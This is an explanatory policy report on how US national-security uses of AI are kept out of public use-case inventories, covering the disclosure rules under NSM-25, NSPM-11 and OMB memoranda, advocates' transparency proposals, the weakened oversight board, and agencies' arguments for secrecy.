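# Public inventories and transparency rules for national-security uses of AI

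## How national-security AI is kept out of public inventories

Civilian agencies of the United States government compile yearly lists, called AI use-case inventories, of the artificial intelligence they use. Each agency sends its inventory to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes AI rules for civilian agencies, and posts a version on its website. The military and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part, and civilian agencies leave out any AI that runs inside a "national security system", a legal category of government computer system for intelligence, military and related work.

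People disagree about how much of this missing part the public should see. Until mid-2026 the debate centered on President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 (NSM-25), whose companion framework made security agencies keep internal inventories of their riskiest AI uses without publishing them. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with another memorandum, NSPM-11, which leaves the reporting rules to a later policy. The debate is now about what that policy should contain.

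### The path of an entry

An entry describes a "use case", a specific setting in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI for its work. For the most recent full round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list uses in development, on trial, in operation or newly retired, regardless of who had built them, and to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure. For twenty routine uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents or unlocking a phone with one's face, agencies needed to make only a collective declaration.

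Each agency sent its list to OMB by 22 December 2025 and had to post the releasable part on its own website as a machine-readable file by 28 January 2026. A typical entry gives the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the vendor, the data behind it and whether it handles personal information. For a deployed high-impact use, roughly one whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety, the agency also answers questions about testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeals.

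National-security uses are excluded from the inventories in two ways. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the intelligence community (the agencies and offices that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates) do not file inventories. Civilian agencies do file them, but omit AI that is part of a national security system. In both cases, OMB does not learn of the use through the inventory process. When a use is merely sensitive, the agency reports it to OMB and then removes it, or its sensitive fields, from the public copy. OMB therefore has a record of the sensitive use and can ask about it.

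OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which pooled the agencies' lists, names national security systems, intelligence systems and Defense Department uses among its excluded categories, but does not indicate how many uses fall into each. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, treats the inventories as an indicator of federal AI adoption but warns that they were never designed to be complete.

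### Exclusion by system, by agency and by sensitivity

All the exclusions date from the beginning. Trump created the inventories in his first term with the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), and the order has a separate clause for each:

- **By system.** Section 9 leaves out AI in defense or national security systems, "in whole or in part". A system qualifies if it meets the statutory definition "or as determined by the agency".
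- **By agency.** Section 8 leaves out the Defense Department and any agency or component "with functions that lie wholly within the Intelligence Community".
- **By sensitivity.** Section 5 calls for inventories only of "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases".

The phrase "as determined by the agency" creates the broadest of these exceptions because it lets an agency exclude a system from the order on its own judgment. OMB's later rules use only the statutory definition.

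Congress put the inventories into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, whose text is reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*. Section 7225 requires OMB to have agencies keep inventories for five years, so the requirement expires around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it. The section exempts the Defense Department entirely ("Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense"). OMB relies on section 7228 to exempt the intelligence community. Section 7225 has no exclusion for national security systems, but it requires agencies to publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable" and in line with laws that protect national-security information.

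A president could narrow the exclusion by system without going to Congress, because it comes from an executive order and from OMB. The Defense Department's exemption is in statute, but it only lifts Congress's own requirement. A president could still impose one by order, and the Biden administration took steps toward doing so.

OMB carried the exclusions into two successive memoranda, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, and its replacement under Trump, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Neither memorandum, including its safeguards, applies to AI used "as a component of a National Security System." The exclusions by agency are less uniform. Under M-25-21, the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses, but it must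 still apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to do either, though OMB encourages them to adopt the safeguards.

So a great deal depends on what counts as a national security system. The definition sits in title 44, section 3552, of the US Code, and NIST, the federal standards institute, reproduces it. It covers an information system that an agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses or operates, where the system's function, operation or use:

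- involves intelligence work;
- involves making or breaking codes for national security;
- involves commanding and controlling military forces;
- involves equipment built into a weapon as an essential part of it; or
- is critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions directly, leaving aside routine administration such as payroll, finance and logistics.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Otherwise, the test depends on what the system does rather than who owns it, so a border agency can run a national security system, while the Army's payroll software is not one. A system that "involves intelligence activities" is covered even if its existence is not secret, so the exclusion for such systems covers more than is needed to protect classified facts.

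Of the three exclusions, the one for sensitivity has the strictest conditions. Agencies may withhold an entry when releasing it would be "inconsistent with applicable law and governmentwide policy". OMB's main example is information exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. OMB expressly bars agencies from withholding a use because it is not public-facing, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. No comparable test applies to uses removed under the other two exclusions.

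One check on withholding has weakened. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to justify each use they withheld. The 2025 form still includes a question about whether to withhold a use but no longer requires a reason.

### Totals in place of entries

Exempt agencies can still publish aggregate numbers about their AI uses, and for a short time some had to. M-24-10 required agencies to "report and release aggregate metrics" on uses they did not list individually, including the Defense Department's. The metrics covered how many of these uses affected rights or safety and how far they complied with the safeguards. OMB added the requirement between the draft and the final text, as FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories* reported. OMB's 2024 instructions applied it to Defense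 Department uses and withheld civilian entries, but not to national security systems or the intelligence community.

M-25-21 has no equivalent, so exempt agencies now have no general duty under OMB's rules to publish how many AI uses they have. The remaining count covers waivers, which are official decisions to let an agency use a high-impact system without a required safeguard. Agencies must normally publish a summary of each waiver. When the use itself is withheld, OMB still wants agencies to publish the number of such uses with at least one safeguard waived and the number of safeguards waived for each. The Defense Department must report waivers even though it is exempt from the inventory, while intelligence agencies are exempt from both requirements.

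The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) shows how little a public compliance statement can reveal. It cites the department's statutory exemption, commits the department to maintaining an internal inventory "in line with requirements for other federal agencies", and reports no waivers, but it doesn't say how many AI uses the department has. At the time, the department was still building an initial list and checking which uses might affect rights or safety, so the absence of waivers is weak evidence of how well its systems met the rules.

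### What the 2024 framework required

With NSM-25, the Biden White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* to govern AI in national security systems, which M-24-10 did not cover. Officials designed the framework and M-24-10 so that every federal use of AI, apart from a few activities such as basic research, would come under one or the other.

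The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights. The next tier down was high-impact uses, in which the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights, privacy or safety. Activities presumed to be high-impact included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or law-enforcement action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and producing finished intelligence analysis with AI alone. A separate Defense Department directive, 3000.09, continued to govern autonomous weapons.

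Each year every covered agency had to inventory its high-impact uses and report them to the president's national security adviser. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose and expected benefits, its risks and how the agency managed them. The inventory had no public version and was narrower than the civilian one, which also includes harmless uses. Departments did have to publish any prohibited or high-impact categories they added to the White House's lists, with classified annexes where necessary. These would have shown which additional types of AI a department considered risky, but not whether it used them.

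Waivers were somewhat more visible to the public. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, with renewals allowed, if the officer found in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do "exceptionally grave damage to national security". The officer then had three days to inform the department head and the national security adviser. The Defense Secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and other department heads had to publish each year the total number of waivers and the number still active. The number of high-impact uses stayed inside the government, so the public could not tell whether waivers were common or rare among them.

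The remaining channel was reporting by privacy and civil-liberties officers, who already had to file periodic reports under a 2007 law. The 2024 framework required them, or another oversight official, to report on their AI work at least annually, in unclassified form "to the greatest extent practicable" and in public as far as the protection of classified or controlled information allowed. The annual reports also had to include every waiver and its justification, subject to the protection of sources and methods. These reports were the closest the framework came to public disclosure of what agencies were doing. But they covered the officers' oversight, and how much they revealed about any particular system would have depended on how sensitive the agency judged it to be.

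### One tool, three operators

Suppose a face-recognition tool compares live camera images with stored photographs and reports a match. The rules that apply to it depend on who runs it and what system it is connected to.

| Operator | Civilian rules (M-25-21), outside a national security system | 2024 framework (until 5 June 2026), inside one |
|---|---|---|
| Border officers | Entry to OMB and on the agency's website, minus protected details; safeguards; public summary of any waiver | Entry to the national security adviser; safeguards; waivers counted in a published total |
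| National Security Agency (NSA) | No entry; safeguards only encouraged; no waiver reports | Same as for border officers |
| Army | No entry; safeguards; public summary of any waiver | Same as for border officers |

In the middle column, the tool is assumed to be high-impact. OMB presumes this when law-enforcement officers use biometric identification, when anyone uses it to pick a face out of many in a publicly accessible space, and when AI controls access to government facilities. The last case would include an Army camera at a base gate. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the match is not a principal basis for what officials do next.

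The right-hand column depends on a similar assumption about how the tool is used. When a soldier at a checkpoint abroad detains people based on a live match, the use fits the framework's biometric category exactly. An NSA analyst's search of last month's footage does not fit that category because it isn't done in real time, but it could still qualify in another way, for instance if the match helped to label someone a terrorist suspect.

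Whether a tool used by border officers appears in the public inventory depends on the system it belongs to. If the tool runs on an ordinary departmental network, the department must list it. If the same tool becomes a component of a system whose function involves intelligence activities, the department no longer has to, even though the cameras, the travelers and the consequences of a false match are unchanged. Under the framework, the tool still went on a different list, but since June 2026 that list has had no basis in presidential policy.

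### NSPM-11 and the policy that was due in September

Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ends the earlier regime. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The section does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25.

The new limits in Section 2(d) bar security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also respect the Constitution and the laws protecting Americans' privacy. Commanders, directors and agency heads are accountable for compliance. The section does not list high-impact uses, require an inventory or require reporting to anyone outside the chain of command.

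Such requirements could return through section 3(c) of Trump's memorandum. It gives OMB's director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for those systems, 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, "including implementation and reporting requirements". The policy "should maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21 includes public inventories and public waiver summaries, so a policy that followed it closely would be more open than Biden's framework was. But drafters could use the qualifier "to the extent appropriate" to copy only the internal risk checks and publish nothing. The memorandum also does not specify whether the reports would go to the White House, Congress or the public.

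The deadline was 3 September 2026, and no public version of the policy appears to have come out. The committee may still have met the deadline, since section 3(c) does not require publication. Section 3(d) calls for a classified annex on the same timetable; NSM-25 also refers to a classified annex (White House, 2024). Under section 3(e), the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others with security functions must align their own rules with the guidance once it exists, and then review them every year. Elsewhere in NSPM-11, Trump contemplates publishing a strategy on AI security and, "where appropriate", methods for testing AI, neither of which is a list of AI uses.

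Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, which makes the successor harder to search for. The Commerce Department's civilian list is now called the *Super Intelligence Use Cases Inventory*. It still covers "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses.

According to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, Congress separately requires each intelligence agency to track the efficacy, safety, fairness, lawfulness and other qualities of its AI systems, under section 6602 of a recent defense authorization act. An agency that complies will have much of the information needed for an inventory, but the duty to track does not itself require the agency to publish one.

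Reactions to NSPM-11 diverged within days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump had removed a framework of concrete prohibitions and safeguards and supplied "no such framework" in its place. EPIC also objected to section 2(d)'s reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens too.

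Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, were more favorable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as an attempt to combine speed with assurance, and wants Congress to write its main elements into law. Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees "more continuity than change", chiefly because both presidents made human commanders responsible for what AI does.

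These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz compares principles and EPIC compares procedures. Disclosure depends on procedures, so EPIC's judgment is the stronger one on that question. The internal inventory, the published waiver totals and the duty to report on AI oversight all rested on the framework, and no public document has restored them. One continuity that matters to outsiders is that neither president required a public list. Horowitz also qualifies his verdict, since he doubts whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. That doubt is hard to settle from outside because, under Section 2(d), the officials accountable for the AI answer to their own superiors and nobody has to publish the record.

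## What disclosure advocates propose and why

The most detailed proposals for opening this record to the public date from 2024, when the White House was drafting NSM-25. The fullest is *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Just Security, a legal blog about national security. Its central idea is a catalog of security agencies' AI that a designated authority checks. In a related Just Security article, *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) describe such a catalog as their recommendation.

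Much of the advocates' argument concerns people who cannot defend themselves against a mistake. Someone whom an agency watches, puts on a watchlist or singles out for questioning at an airport rarely learns why, or whether AI was involved, and so has little basis for a court challenge. Advocates also question whether the tools work. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators that the Brennan Center, after a decade of work on the subject, had found little public evidence that many of them are effective.

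Advocates also argue that secrecy erodes public trust. After Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the scale of the agency's surveillance in 2013, intelligence officials conceded that hiding even basic facts about it had damaged public confidence. A former NSA chief risk officer, writing for the think tank CNAS (2026), recalls the same loss of trust and puts transparency first among principles for the US government's relations with AI companies.

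How much an agency would have to release depends on which of these reasons one accepts. A general description of its systems might be enough to restore trust, but the agency would have to release test results to show that a tool works, and people can contest a decision only if they know about it.

### From catalog to annual report

The procedure starts with the definition of a national security system. The White House would publish guidance on how to apply it, with examples of systems that do and don't qualify. The guidance would focus particularly on the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose work mixes intelligence with law enforcement, immigration and border control.

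Each agency would then submit a catalog of all the AI systems it places in that category, with its reasons for placing them there. An entry would cover:

- how the system relies on AI or other automation;
- the purpose it was built for, and any later modifications;
- what the agency and any other agencies actually use it for, including law enforcement or immigration;
- how staff interact with it;
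- a summary of its training data, and the types of data that go in and come out;
- its privacy protections, and the risks it creates for civil rights and liberties.

This catalog would cover more than the 2024 framework's later inventory of high-impact uses. OMB would review unclassified systems, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would review classified intelligence systems, and the Defense Department would review classified military systems. A system that failed the review would move to the civilian rules. The review is weakest for military systems, because the Defense Department would be checking its own designations.

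For unclassified systems, advocates would also require agencies to publish their inventories, impact assessments, effectiveness studies, and the policies and legal memoranda that govern the AI. For classified systems, agencies would have to review the same documents to decide what they could declassify and release. Advocates assume that agencies can usually disclose general rules and legal reasoning even when they have to protect operational details. If redactions would make an important document unintelligible, the agency would write an unclassified summary.

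Finally, each agency would publish an annual report on its national-security AI. The report would describe the decisions officials made with each system, its error rates, the thresholds at which it flags something, its data, and who may use it. For systems that affect the rights or safety of people in the United States, the agency would also publish statistics on the nature and scale of those effects. A targeting system used only abroad would therefore appear in the report, but the agency would not have to count the people it affected.

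If the border officers' face-recognition tool became part of an intelligence system, the department would have to explain in writing why the tool belongs in a national security system and tell the reviewer that officers also use it for immigration checks. If the reviewer rejected the explanation, the civilian rules would apply to the tool again. If the reviewer accepted it and the system was classified, the public might still get a redacted impact assessment, an error rate and the number of travelers affected.

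Some agencies already publish part of the information advocates want in privacy impact assessments, which describe how a system handles personal data. The Just Security proposal cites these assessments as evidence that disclosure is feasible, but also lists their defects. Agencies often issue them years after a system starts running, or rely on an old assessment to cover new capabilities. The FBI uses AI to help score incoming tips, but its assessment of the tip system did not mention AI.

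Twelve organizations, including EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for nearly the same disclosures in a 2024 letter to the White House, available from the Brennan Center. They also sought regular reports to Congress, strict time limits on waivers, and bans or heavy restrictions on uses such as predictive policing, emotion recognition and the selection of targets for military strikes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not sign. Disclosure alone would not meet the demand for bans, because an agency could disclose a use and continue it.

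### How far the surveillance precedents carry over

The proposal is modeled on the declassification review of opinions from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. The attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence must review the court's significant opinions and release as much of them as practicable. The released opinions are often redacted, but they typically describe a surveillance program, record any violations of the rules and analyze whether the program is lawful.

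Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, argues from these opinions that the government can say more about national-security AI than people commonly assume. This seems at least partly right, because agencies have released facts about programs they had long kept hidden. The fact that a program is secret therefore does not show that a useful summary of it is impossible.

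But the opinions are informative largely because judges wrote them. Judges have to give reasons, and may record violations that an agency would rather leave out. Most national-security AI never comes before a court, so reviewers would mainly be declassifying what agencies had written about themselves. The precedent fits best where the court already has a role. Patel's example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, including their communications with people in the United States. The court periodically reviews the program's ground rules and could examine its use of AI at the same time. Congress could then require a declassification review of the resulting opinions.

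The proposed statistics have a different model, the intelligence director's annual report on surveillance, which gives the number of court orders and the number of people affected by certain FBI, NSA and CIA activities. These are fairly easy to count. For example, Section 702 surveillance had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024, according to Patel, and the government had chosen each of them.

AI often has no such natural unit. Suppose a tool screens a million travelers and flags 2,000, of whom five are real threats. The number of people "affected" could be the million screened, the 2,000 flagged, or only those whom officers then questioned. The agency could truthfully report that the tool wrongly flagged about 0.2 percent of travelers, or that it was wrong about more than 99 percent of the people it flagged. A reporting rule would have to specify which calculation to use, and the proposal does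 not. Some errors are also never discovered, so a low published rate could mean that nobody checked. Annual statistics are still feasible for AI, but the surveillance reports are an incomplete template for them.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia who was a White House lawyer under Biden. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that AI makes secret decisions harder to check for the people who do so on the public's behalf, such as members of Congress, judges, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. The outer box is the secrecy of national security, which keeps most people from seeing what the government does. The inner box is the AI, because even its designers often can't follow how it gets from data to a recommendation. Officials with access to the secrets may therefore be unable to explain their own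 decisions.

*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes how a government lawyer can question a human official about a decision but may be unable to find out what data trained an algorithm, especially if a contractor built it. The lawyer then can't tell whether the government collected some of that data unlawfully. Even without AI, the intelligence director's office once misunderstood how NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the surveillance court.

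Congressional committees have similar trouble with technically complex programs, even when they have access to them. Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders often don't know whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out, and AI adds developers and contractors to those who might be at fault.

Deeks wants Congress to regulate high-risk AI through a law modeled on the covert-action statute. The president would have to approve such uses personally, on the advice of several agencies and their lawyers, and then notify Congress. If Congress couldn't agree on that, it could at least require reports, or create a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. Within the executive branch, an interagency process would review high-risk tools, as one did for targeted killings under Obama and Biden. Deeks also counts on foreign allies, who see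 some American systems and can withhold cooperation.

Little of what advocates propose involves telling the public. Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, and cites the Defense Department's public directive on autonomous weapons as an example. But advocates mainly want officials to justify their decisions to informed people somewhat removed from them. Many of those people could hold security clearances, so agencies could satisfy most of these proposals without publishing an inventory.

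The scope also differs. In the podcast interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks describes high-risk AI as primarily tools that can kill people or lead to their detention. Patel and Toomey are at least as concerned with travel screening, watchlists and domestic surveillance, which usually harm each person less but affect many people.

Reviewers have found two main difficulties. Patel points out that laws on covert action and war powers are written for separate, identifiable events, but an AI system supporting commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of its outputs or incidents justified a notice, and whether members needed data, case studies or simulations to understand them. Patel also doubts that technology companies will restrain agencies, because they are promoting AI for national security.

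Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who conducted the interview, raised the other difficulty. He objected that these remedies open the outer box but not the inner one, because a committee can summon an official who may not know why the system chose a target. Deeks conceded that oversight would probably not reach the algorithm directly. It could do so indirectly, since officials who expect to be asked why have a reason to buy systems that offer some explanation, and Congress can withhold money from a system until it becomes accurate enough. Withholding money seems more dependable, because accuracy can be measured without relying on the system's explanation of itself, which Deeks acknowledges may be made up.

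An experiment that Deeks describes in the interview shows why publishing rules is a poor substitute for publishing results. Lisa Shay and colleagues divided 52 programmers into three groups and had them write software to enforce a speed limit, using real driving data. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued widely different numbers of tickets to the same drivers. Deeks argues that the laws of war would be far harder to code. Someone who has read the policy governing an AI system therefore still doesn't know how the system behaves, which strengthens the case for disclosing error rates too.

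Deeks repeated the main remedies in a March 2026 lecture. Handrinos (2026) reports in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* that Deeks expects Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forces bigger ones.

### How experts received NSM-25

NSM-25, issued in October 2024, contained some of the safeguards that advocates wanted but little of the disclosure. In Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions, Patel welcomed much of the work that the memorandum and framework required but objected that it would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Outsiders could not tell which programs came under NSM-25 and which under OMB's rules. Patel had modest hopes for the annual reports by privacy and civil-liberties officers, because earlier such reports had often been sanitized and short on detail.

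Deeks and Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, focused on external oversight. Deeks noted that agencies had to report to the national security adviser and the president, but not to Congress. Rosen objected that intelligence agencies would run their own waiver process with no mandatory outside board to check them. Briefing cleared overseers in secret could fix either problem.

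Toomey pointed out that NSM-25 gave individuals no right to learn that AI had affected them and no means of redress. Even a public inventory would not solve this problem, because the public could learn that a watchlisting tool exists, but a traveler would still not know that it had flagged her. Toomey accepted that the form and timing of notice might have to differ in national-security cases, but maintained that notice would still be needed.

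Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was partly encouraged by the framework's bans and its similarity to OMB's civilian rules, but he worried about the number of exceptions.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued that China would not observe American limits, so the government should keep reviewing its prohibited and high-impact categories to avoid blocking useful AI. This is an objection to restrictions, and since a published list does not by itself restrict anything, it would count against disclosure only if the paperwork slowed agencies down or publicity discouraged them from using good tools. None of the contributors argued for keeping the inventories secret, so the exchange is a poor guide to how strong the case for secrecy is.

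Patel and Pugh correctly warned that a new administration might undo the policy. Its repeal also undercut a more modest proposal Patel made in July 2025, under which agencies or Congress could have put the framework's high-impact inventories through declassification review or published unclassified summaries of them. A new policy would now have to restore the inventories before either could happen.

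### The oversight board as AI overseer

Patel and Toomey also wanted an independent body to inspect national-security AI. Congress could create one or expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. PCLOB can see classified information and must publish as much of its reports to Congress as the law allows. Its reports revealed important facts about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records and about Section 702.

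The board was too small for the job even at full strength, as Just Security showed in that article. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist. Its budget that year was $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the DHS inspector general alone. Of the board's five members, only the chair worked full-time. In its history the board had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups.

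Under the proposal, the overseer would cover all AI in national security systems, from the decision to deploy a system through its later use, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Its members would all work full-time and have access to training data, test results and models. An official in each agency would notify them of existing and planned systems. They would also have to seek declassification of their own reports, because critics, including a PCLOB member, had faulted PCLOB for not doing so after it studied XKeyscore, an NSA program.

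In January 2025 the Trump administration fired Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The board needs three members to conduct business, as LeBlanc explained in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. With fewer, it cannot open or close projects, although staff may continue work the board had already approved, according to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record.

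LeBlanc and Felten sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025. An appeals court suspended the order on 1 July, finding that the law creating the board does not clearly limit the president's power to remove its members. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* records that the appeals court then put the case on hold to await a Supreme Court decision on a similar dispute. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reports that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. In mid-November, James (2026) was still making the Brennan Center's case for the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

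PCLOB lacks a quorum, but its staff still publish reports. In April 2026 they released a largely favorable report on Section 702, and civil-liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A later staff report was more critical, finding that the FBI's process for ranking domestic-terrorism threats lacked rigor and clarity. None of the recent work listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page concerns AI, and the board cannot start a new project on it without a quorum.

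Congress could still give PCLOB more money, more technologists and a wider mandate, but it could not easily give the board the independence that Patel and Toomey's proposal depends on. A president who can fire members at will can leave the board without a quorum again. Deeks's joint committee would avoid that problem, since the president cannot dismiss members of Congress or their staff. The committee would still depend on agencies to tell it which AI systems they have, so it would need something like the catalog in the 2024 proposal, even if the public never saw it.

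## How intelligence and defense agencies justify secrecy

The law already exempts security agencies from publishing a list of their AI, so they have seldom had to explain why the public should not see one. The arguments for secrecy come mostly from classification rules, freedom-of-information lawsuits and officials' remarks about particular systems. Most concern the harm publication could do. Officials also argue that the public does not need a list, because commanders, inspectors general and Congress already hold agencies to account.

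### What an adversary could learn

The most familiar argument is that a public inventory would reveal intelligence sources and methods. Suppose an entry describes a tool that transcribes a rare dialect from intercepted satellite-phone calls. Speakers of the dialect would learn that someone is intercepting those calls, and could change phones within a day. The agency may have spent years gaining that access, and deleting the entry would not restore it.

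This is a strong reason to withhold fields that identify the data, the target or a foreign partner, and to withhold a whole entry when the capability itself is secret, but a weak reason to withhold an entry on a coding assistant or a tool that forecasts demand for spare parts. Civilian agencies already delete sensitive fields and publish the rest. Critics often ask for no more than that. In 2021, for example, Toomey complained that the public lacked "even basic information" about intelligence agencies' AI tools.

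Officials can answer with what lawyers call the mosaic argument, that entries which are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. The Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), when it let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its mind-control research program. The court reasoned that a trivial detail can help a foreign intelligence service piece together other information. An AI inventory is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because every entry has the same fields and a new edition comes out each year. A patient reader could work out which offices are expanding, which projects have failed and which vendor serves several agencies, making that vendor an attractive target for hackers.

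The mosaic argument is the only argument about harm that could apply to every inventory entry, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost any fact might reveal something when combined with others. Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional connection that itself meets the standard for classification. To follow this rule, an agency would have to identify that connection, and it could often conceal it by removing vendors' names or grouping similar entries. The argument is weakest as a reason to withhold the total number of high-impact uses, since a total gives an adversary little to combine.

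Details of how a system works can help people evade or attack it. An adversary who learns that an image classifier is built on a publicly available model can obtain the model and test disguises on it until one works. Someone who knows the amount at which a screening tool flags payments can keep theirs below it.

Some information of this kind is already public for Maven, a Defense Department targeting program that combines image-recognition algorithms with software from the company Palantir. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, reports in its investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the program. The Air Force Times cites department data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.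 Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Someone hiding a missile launcher learns little from a system's overall error rate, but the rate in bad weather suggests when to move the launcher. The argument that disclosure helps adversaries therefore justifies withholding model versions, thresholds and error rates broken down by conditions. It doesn't justify withholding a system's purpose or the fact that nobody has tested it. But outsiders also need the error rates for specific conditions to judge whether a commander should have relied on Maven on a particular day. An agency could publish the average and show the breakdown to cleared overseers, but accountability would then depend heavily on those overseers.

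### Whether internal oversight is enough

In NSPM-11, Trump describes trust in the military as "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Defenders of secrecy can also point to inspectors general, who can audit AI programs, and to the National Security Act, which requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. At its best, this arrangement is better than publication, because cleared overseers can read the error rates and legal memoranda without redactions, and Congress can cut off funding.

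This argument applies to every entry, but it does not show that publishing any of them would do harm. It also depends on the overseers having the necessary expertise, which Deeks doubts, and enough staff, which PCLOB has never had. The intelligence community's inspector general warned in May 2019 that agencies were investing in AI for their missions faster than in overseeing it, which "could lead to an accountability deficit", as EPIC records. Spending on oversight may have risen since then.

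More recent evidence concerns whether the military keeps the records needed to hold it accountable. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

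When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI "at any point in the targeting process", then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose the target.

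The spokesperson may have been badly briefed or avoiding the question. But if the second answer is accurate, neither commanders nor anyone who relies on their records can account for the AI's part in a death the commanders have acknowledged. An inventory would not fix this, because it lists systems, not the individual strikes in which people used them.

### Withholding under FOIA

Unlike the inventory rules, FOIA requires a security agency to justify what it withholds from each record. Two of the act's nine exemptions matter most here.

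Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. In a March 2025 case, the State Department had withheld the names of countries that performed poorly at sharing information, along with American officials' criticisms of them. A federal court in New York accepted that release could seriously damage national security (American Society of Access Professionals, 2026). An AI inventory that named a partner government as a source of data might raise the same problem, but only in the field containing that name.

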